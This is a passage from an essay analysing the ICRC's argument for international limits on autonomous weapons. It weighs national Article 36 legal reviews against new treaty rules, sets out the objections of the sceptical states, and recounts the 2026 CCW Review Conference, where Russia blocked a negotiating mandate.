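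So the technical difficulties alone show that states need strict reviewers, not that they need international limits. I think this weakens the technical half of the ICRC's case more than the ICRC admits. The difficulties support international limits only when combined with a gap in the law. In its 2019 report, the ICRC listed questions that existing IHL does not answer, such as how much human supervision a weapon needs, how predictable it must be, and over what area and for how long it may operate. Even the best reviewers would have to invent answers, and reviewers in different countries would invent different ones. Skill in applying the law also cannot settle the ethical question.

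Goussac and Liivoja reached much the same conclusion in 2026 about military AI in general, including systems for intelligence and command. They argue that legal reviews are essential but insufficient. Some of the shortcomings come from features of AI, and states can reduce them by adapting their review procedures. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* focused on those adaptations in 2025. The more basic limit is that a review applies existing law. It does not create new obligations, and one state's review does not establish a common interpretation among states. It therefore cannot determine how much human involvement the law should require or which uses of AI should be prohibited.

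Goussac is the former ICRC legal adviser who spoke at the Brisbane seminar in 2018, so her support for the ICRC's view is not fully independent. The distinction between applying a rule and choosing one is still persuasive. She and Liivoja also value reviews for a reason that gets little attention in the ICRC's texts. Military AI has no international verification regime like those for nuclear and chemical weapons, so national reviews are the main way for a state to show others that it can use its systems lawfully. They think a state can do this while keeping its results secret, if it is open about how it conducts its reviews. The ICRC had also asked states to share their results, especially for weapons of doubtful legality.

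If states cannot choose the rules through national reviews, they have to choose them together, but they could do that without a treaty. In March 2019 the ICRC was still asking whether new "policies, standards or rules" were needed, and it did not call for legally binding rules until May 2021.

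## States that found existing law adequate, and the ICRC's answer

At talks in 2018, Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States "strongly opposed" work on a treaty, a political declaration or any other new measure on autonomous weapons, according to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations. The United Kingdom argued in its paper for the talks that existing international law was sufficient. All six governments accepted that IHL applies to these weapons, which is the first of eleven guiding principles that they and the other CCW states adopted by consensus in 2019. They disagreed with the ICRC about whether anything more was needed.

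### Whether the law already gives the answers

The United Kingdom made its case in most detail in its *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document on the application of International Humanitarian Law* (2022), which proposed a manual on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons. The United Kingdom held that the rules apply just as strictly to any weapon, however advanced. It also held that judging proportionality takes a "qualitative, subjective and strategic appreciation" of the attack, and that the people who plan an attack cannot hand their duty to take precautions over to a machine.

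The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) had made a similar point more permissively. American policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it deliberately allows weapons that make "decisions" about targeting. The machine does not have to work out whether a target is a military objective. In the earlier example of the loitering munition, the software only has to match heat patterns. The officer who launches the munition has to know that the armoured vehicles in that stretch of desert belong to the enemy, and is accountable for the attack if they don't.

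This is a good argument because it doesn't depend on machines becoming able to apply the law. The ICRC shares its premise. In its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, it insisted that a human always makes the decision to attack, whatever people say about machines "deciding". If so, an officer who cannot make the legal judgements in the circumstances must not launch, and no new treaty is needed to establish that.

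The ICRC replied that governments disagree about how much the officer has to know. In its March 2019 statement to the experts, it asked whether someone must supervise the weapon for as long as it operates, and whether the operator must be able to predict which target it will hit and when. An American officer and a Norwegian one could both accept that humans are responsible and still answer these questions differently.

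The British paper rather supports the ICRC here. Its outline for the manual lists questions for the experts to settle, including what failure rate is acceptable, whether machine learning requires a new legal review, and where human control must be present. These are close to the questions the ICRC had said existing law left open. Britain and the ICRC disagreed about the remedy. Britain wanted guidance and good practice, on the model of the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations. Guidance is easier to revise than a treaty, but where states could not agree, the manual would simply have collected the different practices that national reviews already produce.

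### Repairing reviews instead

The states also argued that a rigorous review would stop an unlawful weapon before any soldier used it. In March 2016 the UK Ministry of Defence published *UK weapon reviews*, an account of Britain's procedure. Serving military lawyers carry out the British reviews. Australia submitted a paper on its own review process to the experts in 2018, according to records of the meeting from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

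The ICRC was pleased by this, and its position in April 2016 was not far from the United Kingdom's. In a speech that month, Kathleen Lawand welcomed the new attention to Article 36, said states had "under-implemented" it, and called the British government "a key voice" in promoting it. According to the ICRC's account, she also said the organisation was not calling for a ban, and she noted that British military doctrine already ruled out fully autonomous weapons.

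The most developed proposal for fixing reviews is the "functional approach" of Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer and scholar. A conventional review concentrates on whether the weapon is banned or inherently indiscriminate, and leaves the commander to apply most of the law on targeting. Copeland argues that this division stops working once software performs part of the targeting. He proposes that the reviewer identify each function the machine performs that IHL regulates, and establish whether the machine and its operators can together meet the relevant rule.

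For the munition, this would mean testing whether the software that recognises armoured vehicles can distinguish targets as the rule of distinction requires, in each kind of terrain where the army plans to use it. The munition cannot estimate civilian harm, so the commander would have to judge proportionality before launch, and the reviewer would have to limit the search area and time enough for that judgement to stay valid during the search. If no workable limit achieved this, the weapon would fail the review. If an update changed one of these functions, that function would have to be reviewed again.

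This answers several of the technical complaints about reviews. The ICRC conceded in 2025 that a rigorous review "should already lead to the imposition of many of these limits", meaning the limits it wants in a treaty. It still held that reviews are not enough on their own, because states differ over what existing law requires. Copeland's method directs the reviewer to the functions that need testing, but it doesn't resolve those differences, since two countries could follow it faithfully and accept different error rates for the same camera.

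Rain Liivoja, who has taken part in the CCW talks on academic and government delegations, thinks the choice between reviews and new rules was always a false one. In the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*, Liivoja points out that a state would also use its review procedure to apply a new treaty. If governments banned unpredictable weapons, somebody would have to check whether a given weapon was predictable. The campaign group Article 36, which had been sceptical of reviews in 2016, came to a similar view in *Evaluating human control* (2017), where it considered stronger national reviews as one way to carry out a future treaty.

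Legal reviews and new binding rules became opposed ideas for political reasons. Liivoja recalls that the states that talked most about reviews in the early meetings also firmly opposed binding rules, so supporters of a treaty took talk of reviews as a rejection of one. Liivoja also criticises the ICRC for letting its campaign for new limits overshadow its role as guardian of existing law. The criticism has some merit, since reviews take up only about one of the 22 pages in the October 2025 position paper.

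### Whether it was too early to regulate

In 2020 the Australian government held that a ban would be premature, though it acknowledged considerable risks, according to *Australia Out of the Loop* (2020), a campaign report by SafeGround. Britain was still promoting its manual in 2023, when it told the experts in *Risk Mitigation and Confidence Building Measures* that the manual and a paper it was co-sponsoring would build confidence that rigorous principles govern these weapons. Australia's worry is reasonable. If diplomats fix a definition too early, it may cover defensive systems that protect people and miss whatever turns out to be dangerous, and treaties are slow to amend.

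The ICRC drew the opposite lesson from history in its 2025 paper. It counts the bans on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and on blinding lasers in the 1990s among the most successful ever, because states agreed to them before the weapons reached the battlefield and no army had to give anything up. Landmines, by contrast, were already in use when states restricted them in 1980. States tightened the restrictions in 1996 and most banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, but some military powers still refuse to renounce them before their rivals do. The ICRC adds that the bans on anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers did not stop armies from developing anti-vehicle mines or lasers for use against equipment.

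The precedents are weaker than the ICRC suggests, though, because a blinding laser is a particular device with a particular purpose, while autonomy is a way of operating that can be added to many weapons. The ICRC pointed out in 2021 that a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, could turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore be harder to define and much harder to verify than the ban on blinding lasers.

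But waiting also has drawbacks, and they have grown since 2021. The ICRC then knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people, apart from landmines, so it could present a ban as confirming what armies already did. By August 2026, the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) described autonomous weapons as "reaching the battlefield", and CCW states had been discussing them for twelve years. Governments can still object to particular rules, but it is hard to see what a government that calls any new rule premature would be waiting for.

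### Whether autonomy would spare civilians

Australia (2018) told the experts that it welcomed discussion of how advances in weapons could increase precision and help commanders meet their legal obligations. Israel wrote in its 2024 submission to the UN that these weapons may serve humanitarian considerations as well as military necessity. If that is right, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

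In the background paper to its recommendations, the ICRC (2021) replied that autonomous weapons weaken precision, because the user knows less about what the weapon will hit, where and when. It also rejected the comparison between machines and humans. In its view, the proper comparison is between people who attack targets they have chosen and people who attack targets they have not specifically chosen. The second group would find it harder to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack.

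The second reply frames the question well but does not settle it. Whether people armed with autonomous weapons harm more civilians than people armed with other weapons is a factual question, and the answer probably varies. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles over open sea may save lives and endanger hardly anyone. The claim about precision also conflates accuracy with correct target selection, since a munition can hit the wrong vehicle very accurately.

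The ICRC argues more convincingly in the same passage that limits on autonomy do not stop armies from using new technology to be more precise. An army could buy the loitering munition with the same camera and software and have an operator approve each strike. The army would keep the improved recognition and add a person who might notice the red cross on an ambulance.

A government could answer that the enemy will jam the radio link. The ICRC lists the ability to attack without communications among the military benefits that proponents claim. The alternative to an autonomous munition might then be an artillery barrage, which could kill more civilians. The ICRC partly addresses this in its position paper, where it says the duty to take precautions may require a commander to choose a non-autonomous weapon if that would reduce the harm. By the same logic, the duty could sometimes favour the autonomous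 one.

### The rules the ICRC proposed

In March 2019 the ICRC was still weighing four options before the experts: a binding instrument, a political declaration, guidelines or codes of conduct, and better application of existing law, including legal reviews of weapons. It noted that these could be combined, and that all depended on states agreeing what human control means in practice. It sketched two ways to write a requirement for human control. One would demand direct or remote control of every weapon, with exceptions. The other would allow some autonomy under meaningful human control and prohibit specific kinds of weapon.

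The May 2021 recommendations follow the second model. The ICRC asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to apply force against people. It wanted states to restrict the rest by combining limits on targets, duration, area, number of strikes and places of use with requirements for human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off in time.

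The ICRC expected such rules to help reviewers as well as commanders. It argued that if a system is opaque, neither the person reviewing it nor the person using it can determine whether it is lawful. An express ban would make clear which weapons count as indiscriminate because they are opaque. In its 2026 advocacy paper, the ICRC also told governments that common rules would save developers from costly redesigns and "promote shared standards across countries".

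The loitering munition kills tank crews, but its target profile represents a vehicle, so the ban on targeting people would probably not cover it. Tanks would be permissible targets because they are what lawyers call military objectives by nature. The update that added lorries would fail because a lorry becomes a military objective only through its use. Using the munition in a town would also fail if the treaty confined autonomous weapons to places without civilians. Article 36 already requires a state to check a new weapon against every treaty that binds that state, so each state that joined the treaty would have to include these tests in its reviews.

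The sceptical governments could reply that the hard questions remain, because the recommendations give no figure for how long the munition may search or how predictable it must be. One country's reviewer could still allow an hour where another allowed fifteen minutes. States that stayed out of the treaty would carry on as before, and they might be the ones with the most advanced weapons.

These states could also argue that a treaty might seem redundant, since the ICRC itself holds that its recommendations are grounded in existing IHL and that some unpredictable weapons are already illegal. The ICRC answers that codifying a rule is useful when states read the existing law differently. That answer works for unpredictable weapons, but less well for the proposed ban on targeting people. The ICRC's legal claim for that ban is that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which such weapons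 would not pose a significant risk of violations. This is a judgement about risk, and a government might propose an exception, such as a fortified border strip that no civilian can enter. A soldier might still try to surrender there, but the ICRC also needs its ethical argument, which a reviewer cannot establish by applying existing law.

### From a common principle to a draft text

States did come to agree on reviews. Principle (e) of the 2019 guiding principles repeats the wording of Article 36 almost exactly but ties it to each state's "obligations under international law". Liivoja explains that this accommodates countries outside the Protocol. In 2023 the experts agreed by consensus that reviews should consider a weapon's technical performance, its intended use and the types of target. Estonia and Finland formalised their own procedures during the talks, and France issued instructions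 to its reviewers. Liivoja thinks the talks probably encouraged this but admits that cause and effect are difficult to separate.

Durham left the ICRC in 2022, so her successors, other governments and campaigners did the work described below. In 2023 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted draft articles on prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of international humanitarian law" (cited in Article 36, 2023). Three of the six had opposed any new measures five years earlier. Their position had changed, though the title of the draft articles suggests they meant to spell out existing law.

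Later that year the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's new president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. In their *Joint call by the UN Secretary-General and the President of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, they repeated that states can read the general rules differently, and they called the targeting of humans by machines a moral line. The UN General Assembly then passed a resolution on the subject with 152 votes in favour, according to *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*. Asia Times reported that another resolution received 156 votes in favour in November 2025.

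Those majorities overstate support for a treaty, because a state can vote to draw attention to a problem without wanting binding rules. In 2024, 47 of 58 submissions to the UN favoured some form of prohibition or regulation. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* listed China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries that opposed a treaty or were undecided.

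Meanwhile the experts were drafting elements of a possible instrument. The December version of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) provides that states "should" conduct legal reviews "in addition to their legal obligations" and encourages them to exchange practices voluntarily. This adds nothing to the existing obligations of parties to Additional Protocol I, and for other states it is a recommendation.

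In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the draft that reached the experts in August 2026 a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. It urged states to keep the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, along with the requirements for human control and realistic testing. But the draft did not prohibit weapons that target people, and it no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC wanted the prohibition and the restriction included so that the text would not "merely restate" existing law. To support the restriction, it gave the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries troops but is carrying passengers again by the time the weapon strikes.

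### The Seventh Review Conference

The experts adopted a heavily weakened report in September, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). CCW states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Løvold, who favours a treaty, reported from the conference that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough.

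By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". Delegates were also working on a sentence under which the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". This wording reflected the old disagreement about whether IHL was adequate. Supporters of a treaty kept making concessions through Friday night. At about two in the morning they offered to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer had to be binding. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone from the text by half past three.

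On 21 November the conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left its content and legal status open. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules. The 2026 deadline in the joint call therefore passed without negotiations starting.

Løvold blames Russia and the United States, which he says had both been gradually weakening the text, although the specific objections he reports from the last night are Russia's. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised agreement to any negotiations. The British and Australian positions are less clear. A year earlier, the United Kingdom (2025) had said it was ready to work constructively on the experts' mandate, and Australia (2025) had called the CCW "equipped to address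 new weapons technologies". Neither statement commits its government to a treaty, but both are far from the opposition of 2018.

Talks may be able to start without consensus. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had pointed out that a majority of the CCW's parties, 65 or more of the 128, could convene a negotiating conference open to all countries. Russia could not then veto the start of talks, but neither it nor the United States would have to accept the result. On 24 November, three days after the Geneva meeting ended, Spoljaric (2026) made the ICRC's case for human control in *No weapon, technology or method of war*, addressing the UN Security Council, where Russia and the United States are permanent members.
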